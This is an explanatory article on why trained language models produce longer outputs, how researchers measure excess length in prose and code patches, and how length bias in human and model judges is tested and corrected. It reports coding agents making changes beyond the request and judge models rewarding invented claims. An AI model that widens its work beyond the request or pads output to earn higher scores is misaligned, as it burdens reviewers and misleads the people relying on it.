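# Longer outputs from trained language models and the cost of reviewing them

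## How a model's output gets its length and what a reviewer does with it

A large language model is a program that produces text, and it can answer a question in one sentence or in two pages. Much of that difference comes from training. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developers train it further so that people like its answers, the answers meet written criteria, and its solutions to problems with known answers are correct. Any of this further training can make the text longer, sometimes for good reason. Researchers study the excess length under names such as verbosity and length bias. People who rely on models have to read and check the longer text, whether they are programmers approving a code change, managers signing a report, or customers who want to know if a refund is due.

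### How training sets the length

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process. One special token marks the end of the output. The model continues until it produces that token or runs out of room in its context window, the most text it can handle at once (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers can also set a lower cap. If the output reaches neither limit, its length depends on how soon the end token becomes likely, so any training that changes the probabilities can also change the length.

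Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published every stage of the work, and reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Further training can shorten a model's output as well as lengthen it. Lambert shows how one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, responded to the same words in two sentences.

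Developers teach a model to answer by fine-tuning it on prompts with good responses, which raises the probability of each token in those responses. Verma (2026) calls this imitation in *What Broke & Why* and says it teaches the form of an answer. That form includes length, since the model also learns from the examples where to stop. In an exercise Lambert sets for students, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that end properly. The Olmo 3 model for everyday chat was fine-tuned on about 2.15 million example prompts.

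According to Verma, imitation can teach a model anything a person can demonstrate, but not what a person can only judge. Preference training adds that judgment. A rater, who may be a person or another model, chooses between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model, usually an adapted language model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. The developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring text more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and uses the pairs directly to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

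Training on raters' preferences has often made answers longer in experiments, though raters could in principle reward brevity, and Verma lists "the one that doesn't ramble" among the answers people prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) report that this training increased a model's average answer to one set of questions from 100 tokens to 230. The model is small and old by present standards, and they allow that a longer answer may be more informative. Lambert gives an example in which a fine-tuned model, asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, wrote four paragraphs of prose. After DPO, the answer had numbered points, bold labels and separate parts on applications and challenges. Lambert judges that the second answer has more structure, formatting and length but similar information.

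For many tasks, no program can check an answer, but developers can list what a good one contains. A rubric reward turns that list into a score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each prompt has its own weighted criteria, and a judge model, a language model that acts as a rater, marks each one as met or unmet. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Criteria can also describe faults, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them. Suppose a rubric has two desired points, with weights 5 and 3, and one fault with weight 2. An answer that makes the first point, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

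In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used checklists of this sort to train models in medicine and science. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, their best variant did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than training on a single overall rating from a judge model. Some rubrics give brevity a minor role. Lambert reproduces instructions for writing science rubrics that ask for 7 to 20 criteria per question and allow an optional criterion for conciseness, "if brevity is valued".

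Reasoning training uses problems whose final answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, and the program compares each final answer with the correct one. The update then makes the successful attempts more likely. For code, the program runs tests. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to add the primes below 20, and any response that ends in 77 gets the full reward, however the model reached it. This simple reward puts no limit on the working. Models with a lot of this training write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. When asked for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek R1 first wrote four paragraphs about imagery, themes and rhyme. Hard problems can take thousands of tokens. Ettinger and colleagues set the maximum response at 32,000 tokens for the version of Olmo 3 that writes traces.

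Few models go through all of these stages once and in this order. DeepSeek R1 went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice each, and Verma usually leaves out preference training where a program can check the result. A person who finds a model long-winded therefore cannot tell why from the length alone.

### Answers, traces and work products

The answer is the text a model gives its user. The user reads it, and so does anyone who has to approve it before it goes further.

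Many products hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary. A longer hidden trace gives the reader of the answer nothing more to read, but it uses more computing and usually means a longer wait. It can also cost more money, because commercial providers typically charge by the token, as Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*. Developers read traces to find out where a solution went wrong, and safety staff or automatic monitors check them for signs of behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. Longer traces give the people who do this work more to read.

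Developers can choose whether a model writes a trace before its answer. Ettinger and colleagues made two kinds of model from the same base: Olmo 3 Think, which writes a trace first, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. They kept Instruct's responses short so that users could get them quickly and understand them easily.

A work product is something the model makes or changes with tools, such as a code change, a spreadsheet or a research report. Lambert describes the loop that produces it. The model writes a structured request to run a program or search for a phrase, outside software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, often for many rounds. The reviewer is the colleague who accepts the code or the client who acts on the report. A closing message usually comes with the work, but its length is a poor guide to the length of the work, since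 a three-sentence message can accompany a change to forty files.

Evidence for an answer is sometimes where the reviewer cannot see it. In another of Lambert's examples, a model has to give the 50th Fibonacci number. It writes and runs a short program inside its trace, gets 12,586,269,025, and then answers in one sentence with that number. A user who sees only the answer can read it very quickly but cannot tell that a program computed the number. Including the program would make the answer longer but easier to check.

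Verbosity is length beyond what the reader needs to use and check the output, so a long output isn't necessarily verbose. YapBench, a test by Borisov and colleagues, uses a narrower standard. It has 304 prompts for which a short reply is enough. It pairs each prompt with the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient, such as "Paris", and counts every character beyond that length as excess. This works for facts that nobody needs to verify, but someone who has to vouch for an answer may also need a source or a calculation, which YapBench would count as excess.

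Length inflation is growth in output length that training causes and that exceeds any growth in what the task requires. It does not include cases where a model writes longer programs because it can now take on larger jobs. Review cost is the time a reviewer needs to decide on an output at a stated level of accuracy. The definition includes accuracy because a reviewer who ignored it could approve any output in five seconds.

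### Three kinds of extra text

Extra text can be repetition and padding, additional claims, or evidence. Repetition and padding add words but nothing to check. Borisov and colleagues mention restated prompts, generic caveats and openings such as "Great question!" Each additional claim may be false. Evidence, such as a source, a calculation or a line from a log, lets the reader test a claim already in the answer.

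An invented case shows how differently these behave at the same length. An office manager in New York asks a model with access to the company's server why the nightly backup ran twice on 1 November 2026. The model replies in about 150 words:

> The backup ran twice because the clocks went back that night. The server keeps New York time, and the job starts at 1:30 a.m. every day. At 2 a.m. on Sunday 1 November, the clock returned to 1 a.m., so 1:30 came twice and the scheduler started the job both times. The second run saved its copy under a new file name and left the first untouched, so nothing is missing, and you can delete either copy to free the space. This will happen every autumn unless the schedule changes. The simplest fix is to move the job to 3:30 a.m., which occurs exactly once every night, even when the clocks change. No other job on the server runs at that hour.

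A reviewer who has to approve this reply, perhaps the person who looks after the server, must check seven main things: the server's time zone, the job's start time, the clock change, the two starts, the two intact copies, and the claims that 3:30 occurs once every night and that no other job runs then.

In a padded 450-word version, the model thanks the manager for the question, repeats it, and remarks that backups are an important part of any business. It explains what happened with the clock change, then repeats the explanation in a bulleted summary. It ends with a reminder that every system is different and an offer of further help. The reviewer still has the same seven things to check, but they are harder to find, and the reviewer has to read the padding to recognize it as padding.

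In the version with additional claims, every sentence contains something new. The additions include claims that the invoice job also ran twice, so some customers may have received two invoices; that the disk will be full by February; that the London office had the same trouble a week earlier, when British clocks went back; and that a recent update changed how the scheduler handles the repeated hour. There are fourteen such claims on top of the original seven, for a total of twenty-one. Some would be useful to know if true. The manager didn't ask about any of them, and if the reviewer misses a false one, someone may buy a disk or cancel an invoice because of it.

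The version with evidence makes the same seven statements and puts the support for each beside it. It quotes the time zone setting, the schedule entry, and two lines from the log. The log lines show starts at 5:30 and 6:30 in Universal Time, which has no daylight saving, so the reader can see that the runs were an hour apart. It also lists both backup files with their sizes, the start times of the other jobs, and the official dates of the clock changes. This helps only if the evidence is genuine. A model can misquote a log or make up a line, so a careful reviewer will still open the log, using the quotation to find the relevant lines.

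Real outputs mix all three, and which kind a passage belongs to depends partly on the reader. A paragraph explaining Universal Time would be padding for a systems administrator, but the office manager may need it to understand the log lines.

A rule that cut every reply to 150 words would remove the log lines along with the padding and the fourteen untested claims. The person responsible for the server, like anyone who signs off on a model's output, has to judge whether the particular output in front of them is too long to check well. If it is, they can ask for a shorter version, ask for better evidence or split the job into smaller pieces. Those who train the model can also change what the training rewards.

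## Measuring whether a model writes more than the task needs

Length is the easiest thing to measure. A developer can read a model's token count off the bill, and a rising count is a reason to look further. But a developer can't tell from the count alone whether the extra text was worth having. For example, the three longer replies about the nightly backup would all get roughly the same count. Counts from different models aren't in the same unit, because each developer divides text into tokens differently. A billed total may also include a reasoning trace that the user never reads.

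### Comparing with a baseline

Dividing an answer's length by that of another answer to the same task partly adjusts for difficulty, since harder problems need more text. The other answer can come from an earlier version of the model, as when Singhal and colleagues compared answers before and after preference training. This shows how much longer the answers became, but not whether they are longer than the task needs, because the earlier answers may have been too short or already too long.

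For code, researchers usually compare what the model wrote with what people wrote for the same task. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from Python projects, each with the patch, or set of changed lines, that the project's developers wrote to solve it. A system solves a task if its own patch passes the task's tests. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the successful patches of 28 systems with the developers' patches. All 28 systems wrote more than the developers on average, and the median system changed about 122% more lines. One system averaged 15,143% more, but 320 of its 341 successful patches also edited tests or scripts for reproducing the bug, so that figure is a poor measure of the size of the fix.

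Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared models' patches with developers' patches after removing new files, changes to tests and anything that was not Python from both. They divided the length of the model's patch in characters by the length of the developer's. They ran every model in the same harness, the software through which a model edits files and runs commands. The average ratio was still consistently above 1, and for every model more than 15% of successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developer's. Both figures tended to be higher for more recently released models, so added tests alone do not explain the growth.

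The evidence is less clear on whether more capable systems write larger patches. Luo and colleagues found that the 12 highest-ranked systems changed an average of 223% more lines than developers, compared with 118% more for the 12 lowest-ranked. Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's patch length and its success rate. Luo and colleagues compared whole systems, which differ in more than the model, and included tests in their line counts. Systems that revised a patch repeatedly changed 406% more lines than developers, compared with 96% more for systems that did not, so repeated revision may explain part of the gap between high- and low-ranked systems.

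All of these ratios treat the developer's patch as the right length, but the developer may have tidied nearby code or left out a check the project could have used.

### Excess over a minimal answer

A better baseline is the shortest adequate answer, which Borisov and colleagues used in YapBench. Sixty of its 304 prompts are empty or ambiguous, such as "help" or "42", and call for only a short acknowledgment or a clarifying question. Another 126 need a single fact, and 118 need one line of code or one command. Where several short answers were possible, the researchers chose the most common one, and they rewrote or dropped prompts on which their reviewers kept disagreeing.

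The excess in characters is the reply's YapScore, which cannot fall below zero:

YapScore = max(0, length of reply − length of baseline)

For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. If a model replies "George Orwell wrote 1984, which came out in 1949.", its reply has 49 characters, so the YapScore is 49 − 13 = 36. The wrong answer "Aldous Huxley" also has 13 characters, so it would score 0, the best possible score. Borisov and colleagues did not check correctness because, they reasoned, nearly any current model can answer these questions, but anyone using the method for harder tasks would have to check it.

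A model's YapIndex is the average of its median YapScores in the three categories. The test covered 76 models, counting some twice because they were run with reasoning on and off. None is newer than the end of 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, came first with an index of 22.7, based on medians of 18, 36 and 14 characters. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8, Claude Opus 4.5 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 539.8. GLM-4.5 came last with 1,427. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

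A single index doesn't show how a model's excess length varies with the type of prompt. GPT-5 added a median of 8.5 characters to a factual answer and 272.5 to a reply to an unclear prompt. A company whose customers ask precise questions would therefore see much less extra text from the same model than one whose customers type "it doesn't work". YapBench also covers only tasks that need a few words, so a low score is weak evidence about how concisely a model writes a ten-page report.

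Researchers can create coding tasks whose smallest fix they already know. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to repair them. The smallest fix is to undo the planted change, which in half the cases means editing a single token. In one example with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests.

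The paper's main measure is the share of the function's tokens that the model changed, minus the share that the smallest fix changes. Tokens here are pieces of Python code, such as a name or an operator. Suppose the buggy function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix replaces one, a share of 0.01. If the model's version has 120 tokens and turning the buggy function into it takes 36 insertions, deletions and replacements, the model's share is 36/120, or 0.30, and the excess is 0.29. The average excess across 50 combinations of model and setting was 0.195.

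Zhu and colleagues also checked the measure against the judgment of three experienced programmers, who compared 100 pairs of working repairs and chose the one in each pair that was easier to review. When a majority agreed, they chose the repair with the smaller excess 95% of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a large excess, about 18% of the clear cases were legitimate alternative fixes. The measure therefore counts some valid alternatives as excess, even on functions averaging ten lines, and larger tasks allow more alternatives.

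### Removing pieces and checking what is left

For most real outputs, nobody has written a minimal answer, but an evaluator can still find out how much of the output can be removed.

*ConCISE* (2025) applies this idea to prose. A model writes compressed versions of an answer, and a judge model checks that they keep its meaning and the people and things mentioned in it. If the text can shrink a lot, much of it was redundant. To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o pad answers based on Wikipedia pages without adding facts, and asked three people to rate how concise the answers were. The method suits this kind of padding but is much less likely to catch claims nobody asked for, because a compressed version has to keep them. It would mark down the padded backup reply but could rate the reply with fourteen additional claims as concise.

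With code, a program can rerun the tests after each removal. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) did this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* for 6,728 successful patches from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Eighteen models wrote the patches using GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent.

One study split each patch into units, where a unit is either a continuous block of changed lines in one file or a whole new file. It sorted the units into code, tests, documentation and other kinds. For each unit, it restored the original lines, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task's tests. A unit counted as needed if any test then failed. A patch's score is the share of its units that were needed, and the main results use code units only.

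Their example is a function that reads dates and crashes on an empty string. An agent's patch has four units: a check on the input's type, a line that logs a debugging message, the fix, and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the patch scores 1/4.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers did, but that ratio counts the tests the models wrote and not the developers' tests. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. Of the models' extra edits, 61% were tests, 21% were code and 13% were documentation.

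Goel and colleagues counted all test edits as extra because SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading, so removing an agent's test can never change the result. To check whether these tests were useful, they planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' code. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the tests already in the same files and 77% for the task's own tests. Many of the added tests are therefore useful evidence that the code works, although a reviewer may still have to read them.

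The agents' code patches scored 0.887 on average, and the developers' scored 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. Half of the developers' patches had only one code unit, and such patches automatically score 1, which raises the averages. Patches with several code units scored about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers.

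This small lead depends on what counts as needed. Tests don't cover everything a program should do, and a third of the developers' own code units were unneeded when judged by tests alone. So Goel and colleagues had a judge model write short scripts that call the code in each unit the tests didn't require. They ran the scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developer's version. Under their stronger standard, a unit also counts as needed if removing it changes the program's behaviour and the developer's version behaves like the full patch. A looser standard accepts any unit whose removal changes behaviour.

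| A code unit is needed if removing it… | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's version has | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Under the stronger standard the comparison reverses, and developers lead by 4.5 percentage points. But that standard favours developers, because any behaviour lost from a developer's own patch is by definition behaviour that the developer's version has, whereas an agent has to match the developer's choices. The looser standard errs the other way, because it accepts behaviour that nobody requested. The study does not settle whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

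Reviewers can't assume that unneeded code is harmless. Of the agents' code units that the tests did not need, 89% changed the program's behaviour in the scripts. Some of those changes matched the developer's version, but for 45% of the units, the developer's version behaved as if the unit were absent.

The mix was different on DeepSWE, where the tasks ask for new features and a patch has about six times as many units. Of the extra edits, 58% were code and 26% were tests, so the finding that most of the extra is tests is little reassurance for people who use agents mainly to build features. Agents and developers scored about the same on needed code (0.797 and 0.785), but the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59). This pattern did not appear on SWE-bench Verified.

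### Why two studies of agent patches differ

Wang and colleagues judge the extra code less favourably. They had two judge models label every successful patch that was longer than the developer's, and a patch could receive more than one label. About 60% of these patches had a verbose implementation, meaning they used more code than the same logic needed. Between 50% and 65% showed scope creep, or changes beyond the request, and 20% to 30% had overly defensive code, such as checks for inputs that the developer assumed would never occur.

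The judges' instructions described the developer's patch as "the minimal, optimal solution" and required at least one label for every longer patch, so a judge that thought an extra check was valuable had no way to record that. The labels are therefore better evidence of what the extra code contains than of whether it is waste. Zhu and colleagues found similar patterns in repairs where the smallest fix was known. Of 530 working repairs with a large excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch when a small correction would have been enough.

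Goel and colleagues' removal test misses the most common of Wang and colleagues' categories because it checks only whether a block of code can be removed, not whether it could be shorter. Suppose an agent fixes a bug with a ten-line loop where one line would do. Removing the loop brings the bug back, so the test counts the loop as needed. It also counts a pointless check in the same block as needed, because it removes the whole block at once.

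The two studies also combine tasks differently. Wang and colleagues calculate a ratio for each task and then average the ratios, which gives small fixes a lot of influence. Suppose the developer changed 2 lines in one task and 100 in another, while the agent changed 10 and 80. The ratios are 5 and 0.8, so the average is 2.9. Goel and colleagues add up the code lines across tasks before taking the ratio, which gives 90 against 102, or 0.88. The agent's patches therefore count as longer than the developer's under the first method but shorter under the second. The studies also used different harnesses and sets of models.

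Both results can be right, because agents may write code that the fix depends on and still use more lines than necessary. A reviewer should check whether each block in a patch could be removed and whether it could be shorter.

### A measuring procedure

A team checking whether its own model writes too much can do a smaller version of this work. It should sample tasks at random from real use, because people tend to remember the outputs that annoyed them. It should also report results separately for each type of task, given how differently GPT-5 treated clear and unclear prompts. With a small sample, the team will only be able to detect large differences. Even with 304 prompts, Borisov and colleagues could not tell whether reasoning changed GPT-5.2's score, which was 89.8 characters with reasoning and 86.8 without, each uncertain by about 20 characters either way.

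For each task, before seeing the model's output, someone who would use it should write the shortest answer that they could both use and check. In the backup case, that answer would include the lines from the log, which a YapBench baseline would leave out. A second person should do the same for some tasks, and the team should drop any that the two can't agree on. For code, the developer's patch can serve as the baseline if the team counts tests separately in both the patch and the model's output.

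The team should first report the excess over the baseline, both as a median and for the worst tenth of outputs, since a model that is usually brief may occasionally produce pages. The team should then examine perhaps thirty of the longer outputs in detail. In prose, a reader can mark each sentence as needed, repeated, an additional claim, or evidence. In code, a script can revert each block and rerun the tests, and a programmer can look at the blocks whose removal made no difference. It helps to put some human work through the same process, because without the developers' score of 0.864, a reader might take the agents' 0.887 as a sign that agents are unusually wasteful.

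Task difficulty is the most obvious of several things that can distort a comparison of two models' output length, because a model that solves harder problems will write longer solutions. Comparing only tasks that both models completed correctly removes most of this distortion.

Formatting can affect length scores more than one might expect. Borisov and colleagues exclude formatting marks from their character counts, yet one of their worked examples gives 173 characters for a reply that has 142 as printed. The score is 159 by their count and 128 by the printed text. A team should decide in advance whether headings, bullet marks and code fences count, and use a script to count the characters.

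A model's settings can change its verbosity score by a factor of two or more. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V3.2's YapIndex fell from 426 to 215, while Qwen-Plus's rose from 267 to 800. YapIndex covers only the visible answer, so the rise doesn't come from counting a longer reasoning trace. Many products also let the user choose the model's effort level. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public ranking of models on code quality, lists the effort level and the harness beside each verbosity score, and a team doing its own measurements should record both.

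A measurement should also record the exact wording of the prompt, because the wording can change the result. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that the precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro's edits dropped by 40 percentage points without the instruction to make minimal changes. Borisov and colleagues tested every model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation. Most products have one, so a model's published score may not match what its users see.

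## Testing human and model raters for length bias and correcting their scores

A team whose model writes too much will want to know whether its human or model raters reward the extra text. It can't find out just by counting how often a rater picks the longer answer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner and loser differed in length by only 13 or 14 words on average. But the longer summary may also have covered more of the article, in which case a careful reader would often have chosen it too.

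Length bias means scoring an output higher because it is longer, at equal quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from ordinary error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 makes an ordinary mathematical error, whatever the answer's length. A judge is biased if its verdicts shift systematically when the quality of the answers stays the same but something irrelevant to the task changes, such as the number of words. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure bias only on pairs that the judge gets right before the change.

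### Pairs with the same content

The most direct test for length bias is to pad an answer without adding anything new and ask the rater to choose between the original and the padded version. A rater who picks the padded version more than half the time has a length bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for having a model pad answers with sentences that are relevant but "semantically redundant".

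Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave a test of this kind to both people and models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to make it longer, and then rewrote the longer version to make it shorter. Raters compared the two rewrites, so any quirks introduced by rewriting should be in both. Three paid participants judged each pair, and the majority decided.

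People chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. The human figure is based on the 89 pairs left after the researchers removed ties and fully split votes. It is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way but still below half, so people did prefer shorter answers. However, the reported agreement rate implies that all three participants agreed on only about 14 of the 89 pairs, so the preference was not strong.

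The two versions also differed in content. In the paper's example, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds mentions of jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. People who rejected it may have disliked the jargon or the new claims more than the length. The experiment is good evidence that reward models and people react differently to inflated text, but weaker evidence about the effect of length alone.

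A padding test can't show whether a rater would notice that useful content is missing, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on two kinds of pairs: answers expanded with filler, and answers with real content cut off. Three of the judges, including a Llama model, favoured length regardless of content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down the filler but still preferred the complete answer to the truncated one. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge with an overall preference for concise answers. None of the five is a current model, so a team should run both kinds of pairs on the judge it uses.

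Pairs of answers rated as ties can be used to test for length bias, because they are already judged equal in quality. *AudioJudge* (2025) had models that rate speech compare tied spoken answers of different lengths, and every model tested preferred the longer ones. This hardly affected the ranking of the systems that produced the answers, because ties were only about 20% of the data and the bias did not favour any particular system. Length bias distorts rankings more when one system usually gives longer answers than another.

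### Accuracy when the longer answer is right and when it is wrong

If a team already knows which answer in each pair is better, it doesn't need to write new ones. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as a difference in accuracy:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

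The invented numbers below show why this is more informative than counting wins. Each judge sees 100 pairs.

| | Longer answer better | Judge correct | Shorter answer better | Judge correct | Longer answer chosen | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 pairs | 54 (90%) | 40 pairs | 20 (50%) | 74 times | 40 points |
| Judge B | 90 pairs | 72 (80%) | 10 pairs | 8 (80%) | 74 times | 0 points |

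Both judges choose the longer answer 74 times. Judge A does so partly because it is wrong on half the pairs where the shorter answer is better. Judge B wrongly picks the longer answer as often as it wrongly picks the shorter one, and it chooses longer answers because they are usually better in its set.

Zou and colleagues compared how models and people chose between answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, GPT-4o had a length bias of 32.9 points. The calculation treats the human choice as correct, so if people are biased towards length too, a model that copies them will look unbiased. The pairs where the shorter answer is better may also be harder to judge, perhaps because the longer answer contains a subtle mistake.

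One way around the difficulty problem is to change only the worse answer. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) does this for many suspected biases. A model rewrites the wrong answer to add the suspected feature while keeping the answer wrong, and the researchers check whether the judge makes more mistakes on the same questions. To test for length bias, a team would lengthen the wrong answer.

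### When a longer answer deserves to win

People sometimes prefer longer answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions both concisely and in detail, then compared each version with GPT-4's standard answer. The human raters were 25 people from the technology industry with expertise in language models, and five of them rated each batch of about 100 answers. They preferred the concise answer to the standard one 10.8% of the time and the detailed answer 61.6% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results as a judge, with 16.0% and 65.8%.

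This looks like the opposite of what Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but the extra words in the two studies probably had different content. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model stretch an existing answer, whereas Hu and colleagues asked for an answer covering all relevant aspects of the topic. People can dislike a stretched answer but welcome one that covers more. The studies also used different raters, and neither group had to act on what it read.

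Hu and colleagues explain preferences for length by splitting an answer's quality, as a rater perceives it, into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the rater will accept the answer. It depends on such things as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how varied the content is. It tends to grow with length. They assume that

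quality ∝ desirability + information mass

An answer wins a comparison if the rater perceives its quality as higher, and the win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

To test desirability, they kept information mass roughly constant. Pasting the same answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the result won less than half of its comparisons with the standard answer. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also won less than half. To test information mass, they compared the concise, standard and detailed answers, and the win rate rose with the entropy. They also had GPT-4 write answers in different length ranges and compared them with its standard answers. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers of up to 200 words to 71.2% for 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for 800 to 1,000.

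GPT-4's ratings therefore did not depend on word count alone. The experiments show that both parts matter, but they don't confirm the formula's assumption that the two add together. Entropy is also a crude measure of useful information. From the shortest length range to the longest, it rose by 26%, while the average word count rose more than sixfold. It doesn't measure truth either, so a false claim can add as much information mass as a true one.

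If longer answers win because they are more informative, it seems wrong to call the preference for them a bias. A correction that penalizes all length would lower the score of the backup reply with log lines, even though a reviewer has good reason to prefer it.

This objection holds only if the rater checks whether the information is true, and Zou and colleagues found that judge models often don't. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, whether or not it was correct, and then calculated the accuracy difference as before. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. One question was about the name of a park, which the picture didn't show. The judge chose an answer with an invented name, even though the same model, when asked directly,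 correctly answered that the picture didn't give the name.

The 59-point difference is much larger than the 32.9-point difference for length. It fell to 44.6 points when the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, so controlling for length leaves most of this problem in place. Judges may do better on text than on images, but a judge with the same habit would probably favour the backup reply with fourteen untested claims over the one that answers the question. Preferring more information is justified when the information is correct and useful to the reader, but someone has to check the claims to find out whether they are correct.

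### Correcting win rates with a regression

A regression can estimate how much a rater's choices depend on length and then remove that part from the score. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for a benchmark that was popular at the time. AlpacaEval has the same 805 instructions that Hu and colleagues used. For each one, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. Developers could easily manipulate the score. Telling the baseline model itself to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

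Their regression predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(model's answer wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ s)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. The model term reflects how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The difference in length is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length. The tanh function levels off, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,000 to 1,100.

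The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability of winning over all instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.21), about 55%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), about 40%.

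After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, moved up 20 places in the ranking. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The correction can be manipulated too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the resulting losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

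Hu and colleagues argue that the method corrects too much. GPT-4's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%, although people preferred them only 10.8% of the time. Its detailed answers had a rate of 54.1%, while people preferred them 61.6% of the time. But the corrected figure estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length, so it should differ from people's choices between answers of different lengths. Dubois and colleagues found that the correction can improve a ranking of different models, but it can still predict poorly whether people want a brief or a detailed answer from one model.

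Their alternative is to compare each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word range. They used it to check how much of the improvement from DPO was due to longer answers. For the largest of three Tülu 2 models, DPO raised the win rate by 8.3 percentage points against the usual references and 7.0 points against references of similar length. For the smallest, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points, so most of the improvement remained in both cases.

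### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

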